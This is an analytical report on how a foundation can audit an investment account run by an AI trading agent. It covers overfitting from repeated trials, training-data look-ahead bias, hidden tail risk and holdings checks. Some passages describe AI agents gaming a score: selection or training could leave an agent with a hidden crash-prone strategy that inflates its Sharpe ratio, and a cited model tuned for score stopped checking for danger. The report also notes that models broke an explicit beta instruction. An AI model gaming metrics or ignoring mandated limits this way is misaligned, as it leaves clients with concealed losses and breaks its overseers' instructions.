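The record is the same in every row, so an auditor cannot judge it without knowing the number of trials, which only the manager knows. Each change of instructions, model, list of investments or test period counts as a trial, as does each account that the manager opened and quietly closed. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, a single program logs every strategy the agents compose, so the count is complete by design. The foundation's manager could log its trials the same way and include the log in its evening hash.

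Similar trials count for less than independent ones, so *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) uses an estimated number of independent trials instead of the full count. The threshold can still be very high. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had 139 days of test data and 545 recorded trials, which put its threshold at a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4 a year, far above any that its strategies achieved. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 published studies and found no correction for multiple trials in any of them. One study chose the risk setting that gave its agent the highest return in the test period itself.

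A manager who uses a language model can even search for a good return by rerunning the model unchanged, because its answers are partly random. Wang found that two runs of the same model in the same market ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. If returns follow a bell curve, the best of 20 runs would beat the average run by eight to nine points.

### Tests on years the model has read about

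Unlike a conventional trading rule, a language model may contain information about how 2022 turned out, learned from its training text. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) calls this "parametric look-ahead bias" because the information is in the model's parameters. Checking the input data won't reveal it.

Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The model got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual moves, which would be 1 for a perfect ordering, was 0.69. For periods after the model's training cut-off, the correlation fell to 0.25, which is not clearly different from zero.

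One remedy is to hide the names and dates. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a model only price data on Chinese companies. When the company names were visible, the model justified one purchase by a price jump on 18 October, a date it could not have worked out from the data. With names and dates hidden, it cited only recent returns and volatility. Its median return barely changed (−2.1% with names and −1.8% without), so in this case memory affected the model's stated reasons more than its returns. Ten models then tried to identify the hidden companies and dates, and the best succeeded 1.5% of the time.

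Another remedy is to test only on events after the cut-off. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tested forecasts of companies' capital spending this way. The part of the signal that came from memorised outcomes vanished, but the forecasts kept some predictive power (t = 3.44). *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (2025) also found that portfolios built on language models' reading of analysts' reports made money after the cut-offs, with Sharpe ratios between 0.74 and 1.28. Contamination therefore doesn't explain every good result. Xu and colleagues point out that a drop after the cut-off doesn't prove contamination either, because market conditions also change.

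The main drawback of such tests is that they cover a short period. If a model's training cut-off was nine months ago, a strategy needs an information ratio of 2.3 to reach a t-statistic of 2 over those nine months. *DatedGPT* (2026) avoids this by training a separate model on text up to each of several years, so each model can be tested on all the years after its cut-off. But each is trained on only about 100 billion tokens and is not the model a manager would use to trade.

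Ordinary data errors can also let a test use information from the future. Wang tested a simple rule that bought a stock after good news and sold it short after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by calendar date, which let it trade at the closing price on news from later that evening. When the rule could trade only at the first opening price after each headline was published, it lost 0.07% per trade.

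*JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (PYMNTS, July 2026) reported that eight agents at the bank had beaten a 60/40 portfolio, the same mix as the foundation's benchmark. A client offered such a result should ask for the models' cut-off dates, the timing of the data and the number of versions tried.

Contamination should help an agent on old data, so a poor result there is more persuasive than a good one. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) tested strategies on two decades of data. Mihai Cucuringu, one of the researchers, explains in Mint's *Is AI good at stock-market timing?* that the strategies' apparent advantage largely disappeared when they were tested over longer periods and on more stocks. The strategies were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones.

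### How AI agents' portfolios have performed

Press reports, such as Realtid's *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, claim that AI systems choose concentrated portfolios and do not beat passive indices. This closely matches a study by Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, though its findings are slightly different. From August 2025, they asked several commercial models every day for portfolios that would beat a market index, then tracked the results, so the models could not have read about the outcome beforehand.

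The portfolios were concentrated. ChatGPT recommended about 20 stocks and put 18% to 20% of the money in the chipmaker Nvidia, according to ThinkAdvisor's *chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026). Altiorem's summary, *AI managed household portfolios*, reports that Gemini held a median of 4.5 stocks. Without constraints, the models chose stocks that tended to move 1.6% for every 1% move in the market.

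The models beat the S&P 500 by 1.75% over six months. But when the researchers compared each stock with companies of similar size, valuation and recent performance, the lead shrank to 0.64% and was no longer statistically significant. Trading costs would reduce it further. The models had mostly picked large companies with a lot of media coverage, in a period when such companies did well.

Other forward tests are shorter or concern riskier markets. *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* (Business Standard) describes Alpha Arena, a set of contests run by the startup Nof1. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) followed two groups of agents that traded cryptocurrencies. *Retail Investors Put $27 Million Into Claude Trading Portfolio After 19% Gain* (Sikder, 2026) covers a portfolio that private investors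 can copy. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) tested four AI services on Spanish shares.

| Source | Design | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Standard | Eight models, $10,000 each per contest, US technology stocks | Four contests of two weeks | 6 of 32 results were profitable |
| Barton and colleagues, first group | 3,505 accounts with users' own money, 2.3% fee per trade | 21 days, February to March 2026 | 16.2% of accounts were profitable |
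| Barton and colleagues, second group | Mostly simulated $10,000 accounts, with fees but no price impact | June to August 2026 | In the last week, 15% of agents were ahead, against 53% of a sample of private traders |
| Sikder | One portfolio, $50,000 at the start | March to 4 August 2026 | +19.0%, against 12.2% for the S&P 500 |
| *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* | Monthly portfolios, compared with the IBEX-35 index | April 2025 to January 2026 | Simple prompts: no significant gain. Structured prompts: significant gains, average t = 2.45 |

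The losses in the first three rows come from short bets in volatile markets, often with high fees or borrowed money, so they are weak evidence about an account like the foundation's. The gain in Sikder's report is not strong evidence of skill. If the portfolio had a tracking error of 10% a year, its lead of 6.8 points over five months was about one standard error. Its operator runs seven portfolios, and if none of them had skill, we would still expect the luckiest to lead by more than 6.8 points.

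The Spanish result is the most favourable to AI. However, a t-statistic of 2.45 over ten months implies an information ratio of about 2.7, more than five times the ratio the foundation's manager claims. An advantage that large should be obvious within another year if it is real.

Wang's simulations are closer to the foundation's situation because the agents traded large US stocks with realistic costs and no borrowing. From January to November 2026, the six models' average returns with names hidden ranged from −0.6% to 8.1%, while an S&P 500 fund returned 12.1%. None of the 91 runs, which also covered 2020 and 2022, had a significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. The agents' trades did no better than trades in random stocks from the same sectors. Wang used small and mid-sized models, so stronger ones might do better.

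Zhu and colleagues tested ten more capable models on Chinese shares from January 2024 to April 2026, again with names and dates hidden. Five beat the index, but only Claude Opus 4.7 gained from stock selection after the researchers removed market and style effects, and it gained just 0.2%. GPT-5.5 beat the index by 24 points even though its stock selection lowered its return by about 15 points. A conventional machine-learning model earned slightly more than the best AI agent, and its largest fall was 7%, compared with 24% for the agent.

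Portfolio concentration appears to depend on the task. Most agents in Zhu and colleagues' test, which limited each holding to 10%, spread their money widely. Baldinger (2026) found in *Generative AI and Retail Investment* that private investors who adopted an AI assistant moved 7.6 percentage points of their investment from individual stocks to index funds. That assistant answered questions about saving and investing, whereas Carlin and colleagues asked for portfolios that would beat the market.

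On this evidence, the foundation should start from a lower estimate of skill than one half. If only one in ten such managers has the skill to add 2% a year, a five-year record of adding 2% a year raises the probability of skill to only 17%. A manager with better data than these agents had might deserve a higher starting estimate. In *OpenPM* (2026), four of five models beat an equal split among the same stocks when using analysis from GPT-5, but none did when using a weaker set of analyses. The manager should therefore be able to identify what its AI agent has that a general-purpose model lacks.

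### When the model changes

A track record reflects the performance of a particular combination of model, instructions, data and staff. Different models can trade very differently under the same prompt. In one Alpha Arena contest, Grok 4.20 placed 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen placed 1,418. If the foundation's manager replaces its model every year, a five-year record is five one-year records. The auditor can combine them only by assuming that the skill comes from something that stayed the same, such as the manager's data or trading rules.

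The manager cannot make up for the new model's missing track record by running it on past years, since its training data may include information about them. Xu and colleagues recommend checking again, for each new version, what information about each test period it could have had.

Some proposed systems would change almost continuously. The CFA Institute's *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026) discusses a design with about 50 agents, one of which compares past forecasts with outcomes and rewrites the other agents' code and instructions. Small changes in the wording of instructions can greatly alter such a system's behaviour, so an auditor could not assume that last year's results describe this year's system.

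A manager can also hide a bad record by switching models after every bad year and reporting results only "since the current version". The foundation should insist on the account's whole record, including the date of every model change, which it can check against the logs described earlier. It can also ask the manager to run the new version with simulated trades alongside the old one for a few months before the switch. This will show whether the new version takes more risk or trades more often, though not which version has more skill.

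### What a short record can reveal

An auditor can measure risk from returns much sooner than skill. If the foundation's account had a true tracking error of 8%, three months of daily returns would probably give an estimate between 6.5% and 9.5%, clearly above the 4% limit. Low measured risk is less conclusive, because the returns may not show a small chance of a very large loss.

Elm Wealth (2026) found excessive risk in a game of only ten rounds, in which four AI systems bet on stocks and bonds. Claude turned $1 million into $2.6 million on average. But its stock bets averaged 10.8 times its wealth and its daily returns had a standard deviation of 33%, so a prudent trustee would not need more rounds to reject its strategy.

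Barton and colleagues learned a lot about their agents' habits in under seven weeks, from 6,400 closed positions. The agents typically used leverage of five times their stake in both calm and volatile markets, and users largely determined that leverage through a risk setting. Forced sales ended 0.7% of positions in the calmest sixth of cases and 4.3% in the most volatile sixth. Having the agents state how far the price was from a forced sale didn't make them more careful, so a manager would do better to cap position sizes in the software that places the orders.

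Trading costs are also visible early. The actively managed portfolios in Carlin and colleagues' study had a daily turnover of between 3.13% and 9.05%. If trading costs 0.05% of the amount traded, that turnover would cost between 0.4% and 1.1% a year. The foundation's mandate allows 0.3%, so a few weeks of orders would be enough to predict the breach.

An instruction can have an equally clear effect. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to hold 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets, the share of its portfolio in stocks fell in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 30 percentage points. The foundation's manager could run a similar comparison before relying on an instruction to keep cash for the $500,000 payment.

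A short record can refute a claim of skill if the claim is large enough. A manager who promises an information ratio of 3 with a tracking error of 4% should beat the benchmark by 12% a year. If the account only matches the benchmark after one year, the result is three standard errors below the promise. The foundation's manager claims only 2% a year, so the same result would be half a standard error short, which is too little to refute the claim.

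## Detecting returns earned by hidden risk

Tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss, is much harder to detect from a short record than ordinary risk, because an account can carry it for years before the loss happens. Until then, the income from bearing the risk looks just like a reward for skill.

### Selling insurance against a crash

A company that insures houses against earthquakes collects premiums every year and looks very profitable until there is an earthquake. A fund can earn money in the same way by selling put options on shares. A put gives its buyer the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, the strike, for a limited time. If the strike is well below today's price, the put pays off only after a sharp fall, so the seller usually keeps the premium and pays nothing.

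Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, invented a fund of this kind and called it Capital Decimation Partners. It started with $10 million and sold puts on the S&P 500 with strikes about 7% below the market and no more than three months to run. Lo applied the rule to actual prices from January 1992 to December 1999:

| | Fund | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
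| Total return over eight years | 2,721% | 367% |
| Yearly Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Months with a loss | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |

The rule involves no research or forecasts. The fund's two worst months were August and September 1998, when Russia's default disrupted markets worldwide. It then gained 27.0% in October and 22.8% in November and ended the year up 87.3%, so even an investor who noticed the losses could easily have dismissed them as temporary.

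Waiting for more data isn't a practical way to measure such a risk. If a disaster happens in 5% of years, Lo calculates that estimating its frequency with a standard error of one percentage point would take 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = 475 years of data. At the usual 5% significance level, five years without a disaster rule out only yearly probabilities above 45%, and ten years rule out only those above 26%.

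A ban on options would stop Capital Decimation Partners, but Lo also describes a second fund that gets the same effect by trading shares. When the price of one of its 500 stocks fell from $40.25 to $36.50 in a week, the fund raised its holding from 5,850 to 33,013 shares. It sold most of them after the price recovered. These trades reproduce the seller's side of a two-year put with a strike of $25, and the fund would have kept buying if the price had kept falling. Even with a complete list of holdings, an auditor might mistake this strategy for buying bargains. The foundation's ban on borrowing limits the strategy, but the AI agent could still sell bonds to buy falling shares until shares reached 70% of the account.

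### Imitating a skilled manager's record

Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, worked out how far a manager can take this kind of deception. Let xₜ be the factor by which an account outgrows its benchmark in year t, so that xₜ = 1.02 means a lead of 2%. For any target sequence x₁, …, x_T in which every factor is at least 1, a manager without skill can produce exactly that sequence with a probability of at least

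1 / (x₁ · x₂ · … · x_T).

The imitator does not need to know how a skilled manager would earn those returns.

The proof shows how an imitator can get 2% ahead of the benchmark in the first year. The imitator puts the foundation's $10 million in the benchmark and sells 10.2 million options, each of which pays $1 if share prices fall below a certain level within a day. It chooses the level so that each option is worth 1.96 cents, and the sale brings in $200,000. The account now holds $10.2 million, exactly enough to pay every buyer. If prices stay above the level, the account is 2% ahead, and the imitator can hold the benchmark for the rest of the year. If prices fall below it, the foundation loses everything.

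More generally, the option's price v must equal 1 − 1/x. Investors pay extra for protection against falling shares, so the true chance that the option pays out is at most v. The account therefore survives each year with probability at least 1/x, and multiplying these probabilities over the years gives the theorem. If the benchmark moves during the day, the manager sells options that pay in units of the benchmark instead of dollars, and ends up with 2% more units.

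An imitator can beat the foundation's benchmark by 2% a year for five years with a probability of at least 1/1.02⁵, or about 91%, and for ten years with a probability of at least 1/1.02¹⁰, or about 82%. Beating it by 10% a year for five years is harder, with a guaranteed probability of only 62%, so a modest claim is easier to fake than a spectacular one. A more natural-looking record isn't much harder to fake. The foundation's five results were +7%, −3%, −1%, +4% and +3%. Losing money takes no skill, so the imitator has to manufacture only the three gains, which it can do with a probability of at least 87%.

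The proof assumes that prices move continuously and randomly, as in the standard Black–Scholes formula for valuing options, and that the manager can trade options at fair prices. Real options cost money to trade, and a mandate can forbid them. Foster and Young admit that the basic recipe might not fool an auditor who discovered it, though a manager could disguise it. They chose it because its probabilities are easy to calculate. For the foundation, the important point is that returns can prove only so much when a manager's trades are hidden, because an imitator would usually deliver several good years too.

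### Why paying later does not keep imitators out

Imitation also pays well. In one of Foster and Young's examples, a $100 million fund charges 2% a year plus 20% of gains above a safe return of 5%. A skilled manager who beats that return by 10% every year earns over $80 million in ten years, while an imitator who adds no value can expect to earn over $40 million.

*Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) concludes that no payment scheme based only on returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Deferring the bonus does not solve this problem. If the foundation paid the whole performance fee after five years, an account that beat the benchmark by 2% a year would finish about $1.04 million ahead, leaving aside the benchmark's own growth, and the fee would be $208,000. The imitator would still have a 91% chance of collecting it, for an expected fee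 of $189,000. In the earlier example, the fund has only a 38.6% chance of surviving for ten years, but the imitator's expected bonus is still $43.3 million because the fake gains compound just fast enough to offset the risk of a crash.

A clawback, which makes the manager repay past bonuses after a loss, has much the same effect as deferral. The imitator loses all its bonuses if the account crashes and keeps them all otherwise.

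The foundation could go further and demand a deposit D that the manager forfeits after a crash. Let X be the product of all the yearly factors and F the total fee. The imitator accepts if its expected fee exceeds its expected loss:

F/X > D(1 − 1/X), which is the same as F > D(X − 1).

But a skilled manager could have invested the deposit and gained D(X − 1), so it also accepts only if F > D(X − 1). Any deposit that deters the imitator therefore deters the skilled manager too. For the foundation, a $2 million deposit would deter even a manager who can really beat the benchmark by 2% a year, because that manager would make $208,000 more by investing the money than by leaving it on deposit.

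This argument assumes that both managers are indifferent to risk and that the skilled one could use the deposit as profitably as a client's money. Foster and Young accept that a cautious manager, or one who wants a long career, may not want to gamble. A penalty could also improve the behaviour of managers who are not imitators. *Are fund managers incentivised to ignore stock market jumps* finds that one-sided fees can encourage managers to ignore the risk of sudden falls, especially if they expect to stay only a few years. It recommends that regulators consider a negative fee after very poor performance.

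Makarov and Plantin (2015) are more hopeful about contracts in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*. In their model, investors judge a manager's skill by its returns and move their money accordingly, so the manager may secretly take worthless gambles to impress them. The temptation is greatest when the manager is impatient, when its skill would work on much larger sums, and when skilled managers earn a lot per unit of risk, since investors then react strongly to results. Managers who started well and then disappointed are especially prone to gamble. In a simplified version where the manager can choose any gamble, its best choice is to sell disaster insurance, with some noise added so that investors can't recognise the trade.

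A common safeguard is the high-water mark, under which the manager earns a bonus only when the account passes its previous peak. Makarov and Plantin find that it removes the temptation to gamble if the fund's results don't lead investors to add or withdraw money, but generally doesn't if they do. They propose a long-term contract in which the payment dates depend on the manager's cumulative performance. A gamble can mislead investors only temporarily, so the contract can delay payment until the manager's skill becomes clear. The contract must also offer at least as much as the manager could earn elsewhere, or the manager will want to renegotiate.

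Foster and Young ask whether a fee can screen out managers with no skill, while Makarov and Plantin want to stop managers who may have some skill from gambling. How well Makarov and Plantin's approach works in practice depends on how soon a crash exposes the hidden risk. An imitator who adds 10% a year faces a 9% chance of a crash each year and lasts 11 years on average. One who adds 2% lasts 51 years, and no manager will wait that long for its fee. The foundation probably has more to gain from seeing what the manager holds. In their 2010 paper, Foster and Young likewise find that deferral and clawbacks cannot prevent gaming unless managers also reveal their positions and strategies.

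### A score that penalises large losses

Although no payment scheme is safe from imitators, Foster and Young note that some performance measures are impossible to manipulate. The best-known is the one that Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, derived with William Goetzmann and Matthew Spiegel. They show that managers can substantially distort popular measures even when trading is expensive. Their alternative averages a power function of the returns:

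Θ = 1 / [(1 − ρ)·Δt] · ln{ (1/T) · Σ [(1 + rₜ) / (1 + fₜ)]^(1−ρ) }.

Here rₜ is the account's return in period t, fₜ is the return on cash, T is the number of periods, Δt is the length of a period in years, and ρ sets how heavily losses count. Θ is the steady yearly return above cash that an investor with this attitude to risk would consider as good as the account's actual record.

With ρ = 3, a year that turns each dollar into $1.10 adds 1/1.1² = 0.83 to the sum, and a year that turns each dollar into $0.60 adds 1/0.6² = 2.78. A higher sum means a lower score, so large losses count for much more than gains of the same size. A total loss makes the score minus infinity. The value of ρ should make holding the benchmark the best choice for an investor with no special information, so that any uninformed departure from it lowers the expected score.

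Each period also enters the sum separately, so a manager can't raise its expected score by changing its risk in response to earlier results. With the Sharpe ratio, however, a manager that has had a lucky start can protect its ratio by taking less risk afterwards.

Consider two accounts over ten years, with returns measured relative to cash:

| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly results | +20% in five years, −10% in five | +10% in nine years, −40% in one |
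| Average | 5% | 5% |
| Standard deviation | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Θ with ρ = 3 | 1.8% | −1.1% |

The Sharpe ratios are identical, but Θ ranks account A above cash and account B below it. If B's manager had doubled every position, the account would have gained 20% in the good years and lost 80% in the bad one. Its Sharpe ratio would still be 0.32, but Θ would be −57%.

However, Θ can only penalise losses that are in the record. If B's bad year came in year eleven, its first ten years would give a score of ln 1.1, or 9.5%, far above A's. The measure is manipulation-proof on average over all possible histories, but a client sees only one. An imitator managing the foundation's account would score about two percentage points above the benchmark in at least 91% of five-year histories.

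### A test that allows for losses still to come

In *A strategy-proof test of portfolio returns*, Foster and Young (2012) ask how large a gain must be before hidden risk can no longer plausibly explain it. The auditor divides the account's value by what the same money would be worth if invested in the benchmark. This relative wealth starts at 1 and cannot fall below zero. If the manager has no skill, the expected relative wealth next year is never higher than today's, whatever has happened so far. Mathematicians call such a process a non-negative supermartingale.

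The expected value of relative wealth therefore never rises above 1, so the chance that relative wealth is 20 or more on a given date is at most 5%. If the chance were 6%, those cases alone would bring the average to at least 1.2. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is also at most 5%, which is why the running test for a substituted model could stop at a score of 20. According to the 2011 working paper, the test assumes only that an unskilled manager's excess returns form a martingale difference, meaning that past results give no reason to expect a gain. Returns do not need to be independent or follow a bell curve.

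After five years at 2%, the foundation's relative wealth is 1.10, and the test shows only that an unskilled manager would do this well at most 91% of the time. The imitator does this well 91% of the time, so a stricter conclusion would not be justified. At 2% a year, relative wealth reaches 20 after ln 20 / ln 1.02, or about 151 years.

*A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) shows why a less strict test is dangerous. The paper's hypothetical Piggyback Fund holds the S&P 500 and makes a bet every six months that either adds 2% or loses everything. An ordinary test gives the fund a t-statistic of 17, which would normally be conclusive evidence of skill. On a version of the relative-wealth test, an unskilled manager could do as well as the fund 14% of the time. If the manager makes a small bet every month and varies its size at random, the returns can even look normally distributed,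 so the auditor can't rely on spotting an odd pattern.

Foster and colleagues recover much of the lost power by applying leverage on paper. The auditor calculates what would have happened to an investor who multiplied the account's lead or lag against the benchmark by λ. Relative wealth then grows at a rate of roughly

λ·m − λ²·s²/2,

where m is the average excess return and s is the tracking error. With the foundation's 2% and 4%, the best multiple is m/s² = 12.5, which gives a growth rate of 12.5% a year. Relative wealth would then typically reach 20 after 24 years instead of 151. An ordinary test at the same 5% level needs about 11 years.

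The auditor doesn't know the best multiple beforehand, so they divide an imaginary starting dollar among several multiples and add up the results. The 5% limit still applies to the total. If returns follow the standard model of share prices and the auditor uses the best multiple, the chance that an ordinary test detects skill and this one misses it is less than 30% at the 1% significance level and about 20% at the 0.1% level.

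At a leverage multiple of 12.5, however, the limit fails if an account lags its benchmark by more than 8% in one period, because its relative wealth becomes negative. The auditor must therefore subtract the cost of options that protect against such a loss. These options are cheap for a publicly traded share. Foster and colleagues applied the method to Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway from November 1976 to December 2010, after removing the effect of the market. Without leverage, one dollar grew to $79, which gives a p-value of 0.013. Averaged over five leverage multiples and after the cost of protection, it grew to $1,057, which gives a p-value of 0.00095. But they chose Berkshire because its record was famous. If it was the best of 500 shares, the corrected p-value is 0.475, which is not evidence of skill.

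Leverage can't help the Piggyback Fund, because a fair premium for insuring against its hidden loss would use up the gains from its bets. An auditor who sees only the foundation's monthly returns can't price that insurance, so they must use the slower test. With a list of holdings, the auditor could estimate the price, but 24 years is still too long to wait before deciding whether to keep a manager.

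The auditor should first remove the effect of any extra market exposure, as when estimating alpha, but this correction makes it unsafe to stop as soon as relative wealth reaches 20. Foster and colleagues describe a fund whose manager had no skill. The fund doubled its exposure to the US market from January 1926 to June 1968, growing 226-fold, and then bet against the market with the same leverage until December 2010. Its average exposure over the whole period was zero, so the correction removed nothing. After such a correction, the auditor should use only the final value on a date fixed in advance.

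### Smoothed returns and missing small losses

A manager can also hide risk by reporting returns inaccurately. In 2004, Mila Getmansky, Andrew Lo and Igor Makarov published a model in which each reported return is a weighted average of the true returns for the current and earlier months. A manager might report half of each month's excess return immediately and the other half a month later. The average return stays the same, but the standard deviation falls by 29%. A true tracking error of 5.5% would then appear as 3.9%, just within the foundation's limit.

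Smoothing makes consecutive monthly returns correlated, because each reported return contains part of the previous month's. In this example, the correlation would be 0.5. If the true returns are independent, five years of monthly data would typically show a correlation within about 0.13 of zero, so 0.5 would stand out. *The Madoff Case* argues that the risk committee of any fund that passed money to Bernard Madoff could have run such a test in 2007.

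Honest managers can also report returns that are correlated from one period to the next. If a bond trades only every few weeks, its old price is used between trades, so changes in its value show up late in reported returns. Getmansky and her co-authors therefore treated this correlation as a sign of hard-to-sell assets as well as of possible smoothing. The auditor can partly separate the two explanations by calculating the correlation for actively traded shares alone, since a manager has no good reason to report those prices late.

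Another warning sign is a shortage of small losses. Nicolas Bollen and Veronika Pool, in *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?* (2009), pooled the monthly returns of many hedge funds and found far more small gains than small losses. A manager can turn a loss of 0.1% into a gain by slightly raising the price of an asset that rarely trades. The imbalance was absent in the months before an audit and in funds with easily traded assets, which supports the suspicion of misreporting.

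Performance fees can produce some of this imbalance even when a fund is honest. A 20% fee reduces a gain of 0.5% to 0.4%, but a loss of 0.5% is unchanged. Because the fee moves gains closer to zero, the fund would report about 25% more small gains than small losses. The auditor should therefore use returns before fees. A single account also provides little data. Perhaps ten of the foundation's 60 monthly returns would fall within half a percentage point of zero. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least nine of those ten would be gains about 1% of the time. Such a result would justify a closer look at the manager's prices, but it would not prove fraud.

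Neither of these tests would detect a manager who sells disaster insurance and reports the results correctly. Independent pricing prevents most return smoothing and mispricing, but it would not reveal such a manager before a crash.

### Hidden risk without intent

Foster and Young point out that investors suffer the same harm whether the manager is a fraud or mistakes good luck for skill. An AI agent might also arrive at a strategy with hidden risk without anyone intending it. This is inferred from how selection and training work rather than from observing live accounts.

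Suppose the manager tests 100 versions of its AI agent on five calm years and keeps the one with the highest information ratio. Ninety have no skill and a tracking error of 4%, and the luckiest of them has a ratio of about 1.1. The other ten have learned a habit that earns a steady 2% with a tracking error of 0.5%, but has a 2% chance each year of a ruinous loss. About nine of the ten get through the test without that loss, each with a ratio of around 4. The manager will almost certainly choose one of these and sincerely believe it is the best version.

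Training can have the same effect if it rewards a model for returns in years without a crash. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) show in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* that, for a given expected return, the strategies with the highest Sharpe ratios earn regular modest profits and occasionally crash. They suspect the problem may exist wherever the industry rewards managers for high Sharpe ratios. An AI agent trained to maximise the ratio would face the same incentive, even if it had no wish to deceive. Something similar happened in Malenfant's text game, where a model tuned for a higher score stopped checking for danger and relied on a pattern instead.

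The AI agent wouldn't need options to develop such a habit. If shares had recovered quickly from every fall in its training data, it could learn to buy more whenever prices dropped, much as Lo's second fund did. It could also replace the foundation's $4 million of bonds with weaker companies' bonds that yield five percentage points more. In every year without defaults or a fall in those bonds' prices, this would add $200,000, or 2% of the account, which is what the manager claims to earn through skill.

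The foundation's mandate would not clearly forbid those bonds. Its stress condition assumes bonds fall by 5% in a crash, but weak companies' bonds could fall by much more. If they fell by 30%, the $4 million of bonds would lose $1.2 million instead of $200,000. The foundation should therefore set a minimum credit quality and a separate stress loss for each type of bond. The manager can also use Θ instead of the information ratio to choose between versions of the AI agent, and include years such as 2008 in the comparison. That would penalise versions that rely on 2008 not happening again, but it would not protect against kinds of loss missing from the data.

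## Checking holdings and trades

A client can spot weak companies' bonds in an account within minutes by reading a list of its holdings, even if five calm years of returns might never reveal them. How much the client can learn from holdings depends on how often it sees them. Investors in a mutual fund usually get a list every few months, whereas the foundation owns its account and can see every trade.

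### The return gap

Kacperczyk, Sialm and Zheng (2008), in *Unobserved Actions of Mutual Funds*, measured the effect of what fund managers do between disclosures. They compared each fund's reported return with what investors would have earned if the fund had simply kept the holdings it last disclosed. The difference is the return gap:

return gap = reported return − (return on disclosed holdings − expenses).

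Suppose a fund reports a return of 0.80% for one month. Its last disclosed holdings earned 1.10%, and its expenses were 0.08%. Keeping those holdings would have earned investors 1.02%, so the gap is 0.80 − 1.02 = −0.22 percentage points. In a $10 million fund, the manager's unseen actions cost investors $22,000 that month.

The study covered more than 2,500 US share funds from 1984 to 2003. The average gap was close to zero, but it varied widely between funds and the differences persisted, so some managers repeatedly added value between disclosures while others repeatedly destroyed it. The gap also helped predict a fund's later performance. Dyakov and Verbeek (2018), in *Can Mutual Fund Investors Distinguish Good from Bad Managers?*, found an average gap of −0.20% a year in 2,486 funds between 1990 and 2010. They consider the measure especially useful for avoiding funds that will do badly.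 Past performance and other visible characteristics explained only 4% of its variation, so it gives investors information that the usual figures don't.

The gap is also less noisy than the excess return, because movements in the disclosed holdings largely cancel out. If a fund's monthly gap has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, an average of −0.22 over one year is about 2.5 standard errors below zero. But the same gap can result from very different conduct:

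| Gap | Conduct that serves the client | Conduct that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Well-timed trades, or income from lending shares | Selling options between disclosure dates, taking profitable trades from another client, or overstating prices |
| Negative | Paying to build a position that should gain later, or selling to meet a withdrawal | Needless trading, overpaying a friendly broker, or giving good trades to a favoured account |

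The calculation can also create a gap. Dyakov and Verbeek had details of each fund's shares but not its bonds, so they assumed the bonds earned the return of a broad index. A fund full of bonds from weak companies would therefore show a positive gap in every year without defaults.

### Copied benchmarks and dressed-up lists

Holdings can also reveal a closet indexer. Martijn Cremers and Antti Petajisto proposed a measure called active share, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the account's weights and the benchmark's:

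active share = ½ · Σ |wᵢ − bᵢ|.

An account that copies the benchmark with 90% of its money and puts the rest into investments outside the benchmark has an active share of 10%. If this were the foundation's account, only $1 million would be in active positions, and the fixed fee of $50,000 would be 5% of that. To earn the promised 2% on the whole account, those positions would have to beat the benchmark holdings they replaced by 20% a year.

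Calculating active share requires the weight of each holding in the benchmark, so the foundation should make sure it can get these from the index provider. An agent can do careful research and still have a low active share, since moving $1 million from bonds to shares gives a figure of only 10%. An agent that picked obscure shares at random would score close to 100%, so a high figure doesn't prove skill.

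Managers can also change a portfolio just before a disclosure date to make it look better, which is known as window dressing. The foundation's manager could sell $1 million of weak companies' bonds on 29 June, show government bonds on the list dated 30 June, and buy the weak bonds back on 1 July. It could also buy shares that had recently risen, so that it appeared to have chosen well. The return gap may reflect the switch back, but it doesn't identify the cause. Snapshots are harder to prepare for if the auditor picks the dates afterwards. The custodian's daily list is better still, although it misses positions that the AI agent opens and closes within a day.

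### Checking each trade

Once the auditor has matched the trades with the broker's records, they can work out what the account held after each trade. Suppose shares make up $6.95 million of the $10 million account at 11:00, and the AI agent buys another $150,000. This takes shares to 71%, above the mandate's 70% limit. If the agent sells them again before the close, the breach will appear in the trades but not in the daily list.

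As well as the split between shares and bonds, the stress test needs the shares' beta, which measures how far they tend to move for each 1% move in the market. Aldridge (2026), in *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies*, points out that the language models in Carlin and colleagues' study broke an explicit instruction to keep beta between 0.9 and 1.1. Suppose the foundation's agent holds 60% in shares with a beta of 1.6. An auditor who applies the mandate's 35% fall equally to every share, and its 5% fall to bonds, calculates a loss of 23%, within the limit of 27%. But if the market falls by 35%, these shares would be expected to fall by 56%, and the account would lose 35.6%. The mandate should therefore specify that the 35% fall refers to the market.

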